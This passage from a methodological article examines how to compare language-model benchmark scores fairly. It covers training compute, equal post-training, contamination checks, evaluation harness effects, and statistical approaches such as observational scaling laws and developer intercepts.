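Nobody seems to have repeated the compute regression on models from 2025 or 2026. The newest models in the study are from June 2024, and none was trained with more than 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, whereas Epoch AI's GPQA chart extends to 3.8 × 10^25. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) takes a different approach to preparing models equally. It replaces fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which needs only one example from the benchmark and the remaining test questions. After this treatment, models' rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, another mathematics test,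 agreed much better. On a reasoning benchmark, the results were also more stable than with ordinary fine-tuning. But agreement between two rankings does not show how scores depend on compute. Because the use of reinforcement learning has grown since 2024, test preparation may well explain even more of the differences between current models.

### Equal post-training in a study of persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a related method to study whether larger models are more persuasive. Almost 77,000 British adults took part in its three experiments. In the main condition, a participant discussed a political issue with a model instructed to argue for one side. The researchers measured how far participants' opinions moved on a 100-point scale, compared with those of people who had no such conversation.

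The researchers took a series of open models from the Qwen 1.5 and Llama 3 generations, spanning nearly four orders of magnitude in compute, and trained them on the same 100,000 general conversations. They also tested models with their developers' own post-training, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The table shows the extra persuasion associated with a tenfold increase in compute.

| Models | Points per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
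|---|---|---|
| All models pooled | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Same post-training for all | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

With post-training held constant, larger models were clearly more persuasive. Among the commercial models, which developers had post-trained in their own ways, the trend was much weaker and could have been zero. A reader who saw only those models might have concluded that scale does not affect persuasiveness.

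The flatter slope probably has other causes besides varying post-training. The commercial models cover a narrower range of compute, and most of their compute figures are rough estimates, which flattens a fitted line in the way described earlier. But post-training can matter a lot, as two versions of GPT-4o show. Hackenburg and colleagues assume that the versions from August 2024 and March 2025 are equal in scale, and the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain that size would take nearly two orders of magnitude more compute. The later GPT-4o was also more persuasive than Grok 3, which had about twelve times as much estimated compute.

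The pooled slope, 1.59, was close to the 1.83 found with equal post-training, so a pooled fit is not always badly wrong. Here the models with identical post-training made up much of the sample and had the widest range of compute, so they largely determined the pooled line. Equal post-training does not remove differences in pretraining, but with only two model generations from two developers, those differences were fewer than on most cross-model plots.

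### Contamination

Evaluators can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind, because memorised answers don't help a model with these, while what it learns from training on the test task usually does. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write problems in the same style without help from language models, and kept 1,205 as a new test called GSM1k.

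Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k works only if the two tests are equally hard. The researchers matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K or 4.4 from GSM1k, so GSM1k was if anything slightly easier. When asked to find the one GSM1k problem among five, people were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

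Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops (a Spearman r² of 0.36), which suggests that these models had memorised part of the test. The affected models had still learned some mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

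A contaminated family lies too high on a cross-model plot. Because the drop appeared at most sizes, contamination distorts comparisons between families more than the slope within one. But GSM1k cannot detect training on the test task, because a model that had practised on hundreds of thousands of similar problems would do equally well on GSM8k and GSM1k. Test preparation could therefore have a large effect on the leading models' scores even if those models are not contaminated.

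GSM8K is now mainly of historical interest, since the best models were already scoring above 95% in 2024. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a paper mainly about capability boundaries, looked for contamination in newer models. They used AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose questions became public in February 2025, and MATH-500, an older set of problems that was available before any of the models came out. Their regression is

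logit(y) = α + β × logit(m) + γ × P + ε

where y is a model's AIME 2025 score as a fraction, m is its MATH-500 score, and logit stands for the log-odds. P is 1 if the model appeared after 6 February 2025 and 0 if it appeared earlier. If scores on both tests follow S-shaped curves in compute, their log-odds should lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. Models released after the competition could have trained on its questions, and if they did, they should score higher on AIME than their MATH-500 results predict, making γ positive.

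With 90 models whose MATH-500 scores fell in the range covered by both groups, the estimate of γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of inflated scores but said that modest contamination remained possible. At p = 0.15, the estimate is about 1.4 times its standard error, so the 95% interval includes zero but also extends to more than twice the estimated shift.

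The test also has limitations that more data would not remove. If newer models were also more contaminated with MATH-500 questions, the inflation in the two benchmark scores could cancel out. Practice on competition mathematics would raise both scores, so most of its effect would not show up in γ. A release date only shows when a developer could have used the questions, and a model released in March 2025 may have finished training before the competition. An average over many models can hide a few that are badly contaminated. A positive γ would not have proved contamination either, because newer models may have improved more on AIME for other reasons.

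A single suspicious model can be much easier to spot. The same paper mentions a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name that scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they argue that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated jump may come from leaked questions or overfitting to the benchmark.

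More recent reports describe contamination in leading open models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reproduces a case in which Kimi-K3.1-Pro, asked to list its instructions for a music task, gave all four vocal ranges that a hidden grading test checked, although its instructions did not contain them. The paper also reports that benchmark test sets have entered the pretraining data of base models. If this is common, restricting a plot to base models no longer protects it from contamination. One recalled test is strong evidence that the test was contaminated, but an analyst cannot work out from it how many points to subtract from the model's overall score.

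### The same model under two harnesses

A model's score also depends on how the evaluator runs the test, and even the limit on answer length can matter. In the GSM1k study, the evaluators raised that limit from 256 to 1,000 tokens because the default cut off some models in the middle of their reasoning.

A much larger effect appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that presents a test to a model and carries out its responses. ARC-AGI-3 consists of game-like environments without instructions, where a model must work out the rules and the goal by acting.

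ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compacted long conversations so that Astra could keep using earlier work.

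| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels, but at maximum effort the harness alone still changed the score by 36 points. All twelve cells have the same training compute, so a cross-model plot could show Astra anywhere between 17.5% and 99.9% at that compute, depending on which result the analyst copied.

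OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings were retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this effect.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Both uses are valid, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. That made Astra's lead 92 points, but it was 55 points when both models used the Standard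 harness.

Mixed test conditions can bias the slope as well as add scatter. Suppose three models trained with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would score 20, 30 and 40 with a common harness, so that the slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the developer of the largest model publishes only a result from its own harness, which adds 36 points, the fitted slope rises to 28. This could easily happen, since the companies with the largest models also have the most resources for building harnesses.

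One company's "high" effort setting may not mean the same as another's, so matching the names of settings does not ensure equal test conditions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, but gave both the same limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. An analyst who collects scores from several sources should therefore record the harness, effort level and any token limit for each score.

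## Replacing compute with a capability measure drawn from other benchmarks

Fine-tuning every model the same way and testing them with one harness makes scores easier to compare, but a pooled fit still assumes that 10^24 FLOP produces the same capability for every developer. Ruan and colleagues avoid this assumption by replacing compute on the horizontal axis with a capability measure derived from each model's scores on a set of standard benchmarks. They use this measure to predict the model's score on another test. They call the fitted curves observational scaling laws because the curves use existing public models and require no new training runs.

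### From eight scores to three

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each of 77 base models, from 21 families, and a column for each of eight benchmarks. Most scores came from public leaderboards that test every model the same way, and the researchers ran the missing tests themselves with standard software. The families include general models such as Llama 2, as well as StarCoder, which was trained on program code, and Phi, which was trained on synthetic text.

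A model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the others, so the eight columns partly repeat each other. Principal component analysis is a standard way to condense such a table. Its first component is the weighted sum of the scores that spreads the models out as widely as possible. The second spreads them out as widely as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, and each later component does the same while being uncorrelated with all earlier ones.

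Suppose four models take two tests. The table gives their scores as differences from the average, followed by their components.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −10 | −22.4 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| C | 2 | −4 | 0 | −4.5 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 22.4 | 0 |

The first component is 0.89 × test 1 + 0.45 × test 2, and the second is −0.45 × test 1 + 0.89 × test 2. The squared values of the first component add up to 1,000 and those of the second to 40, so the first accounts for 1,000 / 1,040, or 96%, of the variance. An analyst could discard the second component and still reconstruct the scores fairly well.

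In the real table, the first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three together for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues therefore describe each model with three numbers instead of eight. They used these weights:

| Benchmark | Subject | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 0.34 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
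| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| Winogrande | Common sense | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.27 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.35 |
| XWinograd | Several languages | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

The first component is a weighted average of the scores on all eight tests, and the researchers interpret it as general capability. GSM8K has the largest weight and TruthfulQA almost none, partly because the researchers did not rescale the scores first, so tests with widely spread scores count for more. On TruthfulQA, all the models scored between about 32% and 60%.

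The researchers call the second component "reasoning capability" and the third "programming capability", but these labels fit less well. The second component rises with GSM8K and HumanEval scores and falls with HellaSwag scores. In OPT, an older family from Meta, the HellaSwag score rises from 31% for the smallest model to 76% for the largest, while the HumanEval score never gets much above 1%. Under the weights in the table, OPT's "reasoning capability" therefore falls steeply as the models get larger, although the larger models are no worse at programming.

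### A separate line for each family

The next equation connects these components to compute within each family:

S_m ≈ θ_f × log(C_m) + ν_f

S_m stands for the three components of model m, and C_m for its training compute. θ_f is the change in each component for a tenfold increase in compute, and ν_f is the starting level. Each family again has its own values of θ_f and ν_f.

For the first component, a straight line fits each of the twelve families that Ruan and colleagues plotted, with an R² of at least 0.94. The slopes range from 0.13 for OPT to 0.52 for Llama 2 and 0.58 for Code Llama. The researchers interpret the slope, θ_f, as a family's compute efficiency, but some of the differences between slopes come from the tests. Every OPT model scores about as well as guessing on MMLU, so anything the larger ones have learned does not show up in their scores. The three Llama 2 models rise from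 44% to 70% on the same test.

The other two components follow compute less closely. The second rises with compute in some families and falls in others. In Falcon and Qwen 1.5 it hardly changes, with R² values of 0.00 and 0.08, so compute explains little of the variation in this component within those families. These values do not contradict the equation, because a flat line has a low R² even when it is the right line.

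The last equation connects the components to the score on the target test:

σ⁻¹(Y_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

Y_m is the model's accuracy on the target, as a fraction, and σ⁻¹ turns it into log-odds, as in the logistic curve described earlier. β contains one weight for each component, and α is a constant. The researchers also let the curve start above zero, but this was unnecessary for most of their fits. Within one family, substituting the equation for S_m gives an ordinary logistic curve in compute.

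The last equation has no subscript f, so it predicts the same target score for any two models with the same three components, regardless of their families or training compute. The method depends on this assumption, which later latent-variable models relax by adding separate terms for developers and training data.

### Llama-2-equivalent compute

The right-hand side of the last equation is a single number, P, measured in log-odds. To make it easier to interpret, Ruan and colleagues convert it into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to do equally well. Within the Llama 2 family, P follows a straight line:

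P = w × log10(C) + b

Solving for C gives the equivalent compute of any model whose P is known:

log10(C_equivalent) = (P − b) / w

Suppose w is 1.5 and b is −35. A model with P = 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 62%, then has an equivalent compute whose base-10 logarithm is (0.5 + 35) / 1.5 = 23.67, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If its developer used 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train it, the model is 2.3 times as compute-efficient as Llama 2 on that target.

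A model's efficiency can differ a great deal between targets, because each target has its own β. Microsoft's phi-2 was trained with about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Applying the researchers' published formulas to its benchmark scores gives these equivalents:

| Target | Llama-2-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Multiple of phi-2's own compute |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 8.4 × 10^22 | 4 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.7 × 10^23 | 12 |
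| GSM8K, simple prompt | 6.1 × 10^23 | 27 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, simple prompt | 1.1 × 10^24 | 50 |

Ruan and colleagues call the Phi family a clear outlier and think this is probably because the compute estimates leave out the generation of its synthetic training text. This omission cannot explain why the efficiency multiple relative to Llama 2 varies more than tenfold between targets, so anyone who quotes a family's multiple should also name the target.

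The Llama 2 line is also fitted to only three models, trained with 8.4 × 10^22 to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the conversion can fail badly outside that range. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, was trained with 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. On the first component alone, it matches a hypothetical Llama 2 model trained with 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP, so it appears 36 times as efficient, even though it scores at chance on MMLU and solves no HumanEval problems. This happens because the Llama 2 line, extended that far down, falls below the level of a model that only guesses.

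### Tests on larger models

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. They calculated the component weights from those 47 models only. For comparison, they fitted a pooled logistic curve that predicted scores from training compute alone.

Four of the targets were tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Other researchers had described these four tasks as emergent. On the two arithmetic tasks, many of the 47 models were already close to perfect, so the study's researchers fitted those curves only to models with up to a quarter of Llama 2 7B's compute. They also removed GSM8K from the inputs because it involves the same skills.

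The other targets were GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers tested each benchmark with a simple prompt and with chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model worked examples so that it writes out its own steps. On GSM8K they also tried self-consistency, which samples five chains of thought and combines their answers.

The table gives the typical error in percentage points, which is the square root of the reported mean squared error. The BIG-Bench and BIG-Bench Hard scores are adjusted for guessing. The last two columns come from versions of the plots that include models released after the paper's first edition.

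| Target | Compute only | Capability | Compute only, with later models | Capability, with later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 13 | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 11 | 35 | 10 |
| GSM8K, simple prompt | 6 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19 | 7 | 21 | 8 |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 19 | 7 | 21 | 8 |
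| BIG-Bench Hard, simple prompt | 8 | 5 | – | – |
| BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought | 6 | 10 | – | – |

The capability measure predicted eight of the nine targets better than compute did, usually with less than half the error. The exception was BIG-Bench Hard with chain of thought. The researchers were surprised that compute worked so well there and suggested that averaging over many tasks removes much of the noise, which agrees with Owen's result for the same benchmark.

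When models from different families are pooled, a curve fitted to compute alone predicts less accurately than one fitted to the capability measure, but compute fits within a single family sometimes did well. A compute curve fitted to the smaller Qwen 1.5 models predicted the larger ones' scores to within about 2 points on unscrambling words, but missed by about 7 points on questions in Persian. Fits to the OPT models were also accurate on only one of two tasks. The researchers conclude that single-family fits typically need at least five models.

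The results also depend on the number of components. On three-digit subtraction, the typical prediction error was 60 points with one component, 13 with three and 22 with four. Ruan and colleagues chose three partly because it gave the best predictions across most of their experiments. They therefore relied partly on the held-out models for a choice they should ideally have made without them.

The choice of cutoff between small and large models also affects the comparison. When the researchers applied the usual cutoff to subtraction, the compute-only curve missed by 5 points and the capability measure by 18. They write that the capability measure still performs better at this cutoff, but that is true only of the other three arithmetic tasks they tried. They also varied the cutoff systematically on the four BIG-Bench tasks, once by compute and once by accuracy. They count seven of these eight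 comparisons as clear wins for the capability measure, but one of the seven was practically a tie.

The method did worst on a task in which models convert text into the International Phonetic Alphabet. Its prediction was off by 31 points, though the compute-only curve was off by 65. The researchers suspect that their benchmarks do not cover this skill. If so, the error reflects a basic limit of the approach, because the components can only capture abilities that at least one of the input benchmarks measures.

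Prediction error also depends heavily on which models are included in the fit. So that others would not have to test 47 models, the researchers looked for smaller sets made up of whole model families and spread widely across the range of capabilities, since widely spaced points determine a slope more precisely. The typical prediction error on GSM8K with chain of thought was 11 points with 12 models chosen this way, compared with 40 points with one random selection of 20 models.

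### Agents and prompting methods

The capability measure can include models whose developers have not disclosed their training compute. Ruan and colleagues used the measure to predict scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, which test how well models carry out tasks over many steps. They held out the top tenth of the models on each benchmark, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions for the held-out models were typically off by 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 points on AgentBoard.

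With so few models held out, the close agreement may be partly luck. In a harder version of the AgentBench test, with a fifth of the models held out, the typical error rose to 8 points and the predictions tended to be too low.

HumanEval had the largest weight in both formulas, and the researchers concluded that programming ability drives agent performance. The weights reflect which scores tend to occur together in this set of models, and they are not reliable enough to establish a cause. GSM8K has a weight of 2.28 in the AgentBoard formula and −0.42 in the AgentBench one, while MMLU's weights are −0.10 and 2.34 respectively. The formula for three-digit subtraction gives its largest weight, 34, to XWinograd, a test of language understanding in several languages, yet few people would expect teaching a model more languages to improve its subtraction.

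The case for the method is stronger when the question is how much a prompting technique will help. The researchers fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with a simple prompt and another to scores with chain of thought:

simple prompt: log-odds = 1.09 × log10(C / 10^21) − 4.77

chain of thought: log-odds = 2.04 × log10(C / 10^21) − 5.53

Here C is Llama-2-equivalent compute. For Llama 2 7B, the curves give about 6% without chain of thought and 17% with it. For Llama 2 70B, they give 17% and 61%, so the benefit grows from about 10 points to 44. Self-consistency adds less, about 4 points on top of chain of thought for the 7B model and 12 for the 70B model.

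The researchers tried both prompts on the same models, so differences between training recipes cannot explain the gap between the two curves at a given level of capability. The curves therefore support a causal claim about prompting, but not about compute. They also show why a researcher who tests a technique only on small models could underestimate it.

### What the forecasts registered in 2024 predicted

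The choice of components and cutoffs could have suited the original 77 models by chance. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and committed to checking them four months later. By September they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1-405B and Qwen2-72B. With these models included, the typical prediction error changed by at most about 2 points on each of the seven targets, and the capability measure still predicted scores much more accurately than compute did. They describe the predictions for GSM8K with a simple prompt as "a bit off".

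They also fitted new curves for three benchmarks from an updated public leaderboard. Predictions from the capability measure were off by 3 points on GPQA, 5 on MATH Level 5 and 4 on BIG-Bench Hard, while predictions from compute alone were off by 5, 11 and 16. They left out MMLU-Pro because it would have been too easy to predict from the existing inputs.

The registered formulas predict benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. Nobody could have used them in May 2024 to forecast how well Llama 3.1-405B would unscramble words, because they need the model's results on MMLU, HellaSwag and the other input benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues added a clarification to the paper in July 2024, stressing that the predictions rely on benchmark scores and not on training compute. The check therefore shows that the relationship between benchmarks held for new models released over several months. This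 is useful to an evaluator who has results from tests that are easy to run and wants to predict results on tests that are harder to run.

A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger training run has no scores for the new model. It must first predict the three components from compute, using the line for its own model family, and then predict the target from the components. Errors in the first prediction carry over into the second. If the developer has changed its training recipe, it has no family line to use until it has trained several smaller models. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike standard scaling laws, theirs do not directly translate to pretraining.

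Even a line that fits one model family well may not show the effect of compute alone. The researchers list 2.4 trillion training tokens for Qwen 1.5 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 4 trillion for those with 7 to 32 billion, and 3 trillion for the model with 72 billion. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, therefore did not follow one simple rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. The researchers name such differences within families as a limitation of their method.

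### Inflated and overlapping inputs

The capability measure also inherits the effects of test preparation. The two tests with the largest weights in the first component are MMLU and GSM8K, where Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found newer models ahead by 7.3 and 19.1 points before fine-tuning. Together, leads of that size would raise the component by

0.45 × 0.073 + 0.55 × 0.191 = 0.138

At Llama 2's slope of 0.52, this equals 0.27 orders of magnitude, so a family with that much extra preparation would look about 1.8 times as efficient as an otherwise identical one.

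How much this harms a prediction depends on the target benchmark. In the formula for GSM8K with chain of thought, 7.3 extra points on MMLU add 0.37 to the log-odds, which raises a predicted score of 50% to 59%. If the preparation helps only on MMLU, that prediction will be about nine points too high. But a developer that prepares a model for MMLU may well prepare it for GSM8K too, and then the higher prediction could be correct. Accurate predictions therefore do not show that the components measure underlying ability, because preparation can raise both the inputs and the target score.

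Contamination usually affects particular tests, so it is more likely to cause visible errors. If one of several inputs is inflated, the others limit the effect on the prediction unless the inflated one has a very large weight. In the subtraction formula, one extra point on XWinograd moves the prediction from 50% to 58%. The researchers say their assumptions do not account for contamination.

Overlap between the input benchmarks and the target can make predictions look better than they are. In the extreme case, an analyst who included the target among the inputs could predict it perfectly and learn nothing. Removing GSM8K from the inputs when predicting arithmetic or GSM8K itself was a sensible precaution. HumanEval remained an input in both cases, and GSM8K remained an input when predicting the agent benchmarks. There is no clear point at which two tests become too similar, so readers have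 to judge the overlap for each target.

### Newer models and reasoning effort

The original inputs are now too easy for the best models. In the researchers' table, GPT-4 scores 96% on ARC-Challenge and 95% on HellaSwag. The old formulas also limit how high a prediction can go. A model with perfect scores on all seven inputs to the AgentBoard formula would get a predicted success rate of only 59%, so the formula cannot describe models that do much better. Applying the method to current models requires harder input benchmarks and a new fit.

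Reasoning models add a further difficulty because their scores depend on how the evaluator lets them work. The 2024 tests included no such models, and Ruan and colleagues left the use of more compute during answering to future work. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between extending a single line of reasoning, sampling many complete answers and choosing among them, and searching over partial solutions, and it warns against treating these as interchangeable ways of using the same compute budget.

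A reasoning model can have a different set of capability components at each setting for how much it reasons. If the input scores come from a leaderboard that allows little reasoning and the target score comes from a test that allows a lot, the prediction will probably be too low. Even with the same settings for every test, an evaluator would have to check whether a few components summarise these models equally well, and whether one β still fits models from different developers.

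## Statistical models that let developers and training data differ

An analyst can also keep compute in the equation and add terms for other differences between the language models. The simplest approach is to give each developer and each release period its own intercept. In more elaborate approaches, analysts estimate hidden skills, include the published composition of the training data, or compare only language models built on the same base model.

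### An intercept for each developer and release period

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how much of a model's performance comes from methods that its developer keeps to itself. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, and fitted this regression:

logit(y) = β₀ + β × log10(C) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

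Here y is the score adjusted for guessing and C is training compute, calculated with the 6ND rule. The intercept δ_t applies to every model released in period t, and ν_j to every model from developer j. The residual ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. There are three release periods. The first lasts twelve months and the other two last nine months each. Ten large developers have their own intercepts. The other developers fall into three groups by average model size (small, medium and large), and each group shares one intercept. The researchers left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use to answer questions.

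Any intercept can be converted into a multiple of compute:

M = 10^(δ / β)

The intercept for the last period is 0.692 higher than for the first, and the slope is 0.789, so M is 10^0.877, or about 7.5. A developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical model from the last period. All of this gain came between the first and second periods. The second period's intercept, 0.702, is slightly higher than the last period's, which would mean that shared methods stopped improving in 2024. That seems unlikely, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

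The researchers also fitted the regression to smaller samples. The last column applies the conversion to each sample's published coefficients.

| Sample | Models | Slope | Shared progress, first to last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5× |
| Ten large developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2× |
| Their models below median compute | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7× |
| Their models above median compute | 61 | 0.47 | 51× |

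The slope for the larger models is less than half the slope for the smaller ones, and dividing by that shallower slope turns a moderate gain in log-odds into a very large multiple of compute. A single figure for shared progress therefore depends heavily on assuming that compute has the same effect at every scale. The researchers found no significant change in the slope between periods, but this does not rule out a difference between small and large models.

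Mertens and colleagues credit compute with 80–90% of performance at the frontier. That range comes mainly from the best models in the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B (adjusted score 30.2%) and GPT-4.5 (84.6%). The researchers added up the terms of the equation for each model and calculated compute's share of the sum, which was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the level of compute that is treated as zero. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if that level is about 10^18 FLOP. If it were 10^22 FLOP, the shares would be 52% and 81%, respectively.

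The difference between the two models does not depend on a starting point. GPT-4.5's log-odds are 2.5 higher, and the regression attributes +2.9 to compute, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to the developer and −1.3 to the individual models, with small rounding differences. The compute term is larger than the whole improvement, but it depends on the slope used, because it is the slope multiplied by a gap of 3.7 orders of magnitude in compute. With the slope for the large developers' larger models, it would be +1.7.

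The compute gap is also doubtful. The researchers took their estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates for closed models. That is four times what GPT-5 would have needed for pretraining if it had continued the trend of earlier GPT generations. If the estimate is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls by 0.8.

As a check, the researchers dropped the models with estimates from that website, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model in the last period. Compute then accounts for 1.5 of the rise, which is about 1.8 judging by the two scores. However, this check also appears to contain an error. The compute listed for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches the 6ND rule applied to all 671 billion of its parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only those active parameters gives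 about 10^24.5 FLOP, and at the same slope compute contributes only 0.5. The evidence that compute dominates at the frontier is therefore much weaker than it appears from the percentages.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and the residual accounts for 47%. Much of the residual comes from differences between models by the same developer. Among the ten large developers, a model at the 90th percentile of the residual turns compute into MMLU-Pro performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, the ratio is 186. These gaps probably overstate real differences in efficiency, because the residual also reflects test preparation, the effects of fine-tuning and errors in the compute figures. The researchers found token counts for 211 base models, which underlie 770 of the leaderboard's entries, so many fine-tuned models were assigned their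 base model's count.

DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft and Nvidia use it about 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft trained its Phi models on synthetic text, and Nvidia made its Minitron models by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. In both cases, the compute figures exclude the compute used for the teacher, the model that generated the text or was imitated. The researchers count teacher models as part of a developer's "secret sauce", so this exclusion fits their definition. But the estimate does not mean that Nvidia could train a model from scratch with a sixtieth of the usual compute.

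Developer and period intercepts remove only differences that stay constant within a developer or a period. If a developer trains its larger models on better data, the slope still includes the gain from the data, as in the example of families A and B. Similarly, if a developer's models get larger while its methods improve faster than the rest of the field's, the slope includes the gain from that extra improvement.

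The correction is even weaker for most of the sample, because the ten large developers account for only 122 of the 809 models. The other 687 share three intercepts, so differences between two small developers, for example, still affect the slope.

### Shared skills and family-specific efficiency

A developer planning a larger version of an existing model needs a forecast for that model's family. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues argue in *Sloth* (2024) that earlier methods were either too rigid or too flexible for this. Owen's curves do not account for a model's family. Ruan and colleagues allow each family its own slope and intercept, which an analyst cannot estimate from one or two models. They also predicted scores for models that developers had already trained and tested. Both methods assume that parameters and training tokens matter only through total compute.

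Sloth, short for "skills scaling laws", assumes that a few hidden skills determine scores on all benchmarks. For skill k of a model in family f, the equation is

θ_k = α_fk + β_k1 × log(N) + β_k2 × log(D) + β_k3 × log(N) × log(D)

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. The intercept α_fk measures how efficiently a family turns these resources into the skill, while the three slopes are the same for every family. The last term allows extra data to help a large model more, or less, than a small one. The score on benchmark j is then

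score_j = γ_j + (1 − γ_j) × σ(λ_j · θ + b_j)

where γ_j is the score from guessing, λ_j gives the weight of each skill on that benchmark, b_j is a constant, and σ turns log-odds into a fraction. In the most flexible version, a small neural network learns the shape of σ for each benchmark.

Sharing slopes makes it possible to forecast from a single model. Suppose a family's smallest model scores 40% on a benchmark where the chance score is zero, and the shared slopes imply that the next size up adds 0.8 to the log-odds. The forecast for the larger model is then 60%. If this family actually gains 1.2, the larger model will score 69%, and no one could have predicted the difference from the smaller model.

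The data cover 30 model families and 12 benchmarks from two editions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. The researchers held out each family in turn, keeping only its smallest model in the fit, and predicted the scores of its larger models. When they tested a base family, they also removed its instruction-tuned counterpart, and vice versa. Sloth often had lower errors than the alternatives, which included a pooled compute curve and a version of Ruan and colleagues' method adapted to models that have not yet been trained. Fitting each benchmark separately instead of through shared skills gave similar or larger errors. On some benchmarks, a version of Sloth with one intercept for all families predicted about as well as the full model, so differences between families matter more on some benchmarks than on others.

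In the fit with three skills, the one the researchers call "reasoning" seems to depend mostly on the number of parameters, while "knowledge" seems to depend strongly on both parameters and training tokens. The third, "instruction following", mainly reflects scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as using a word a set number of times. Instruction tuning raises this skill sharply. This interpretation no longer held when the researchers tried four skills.

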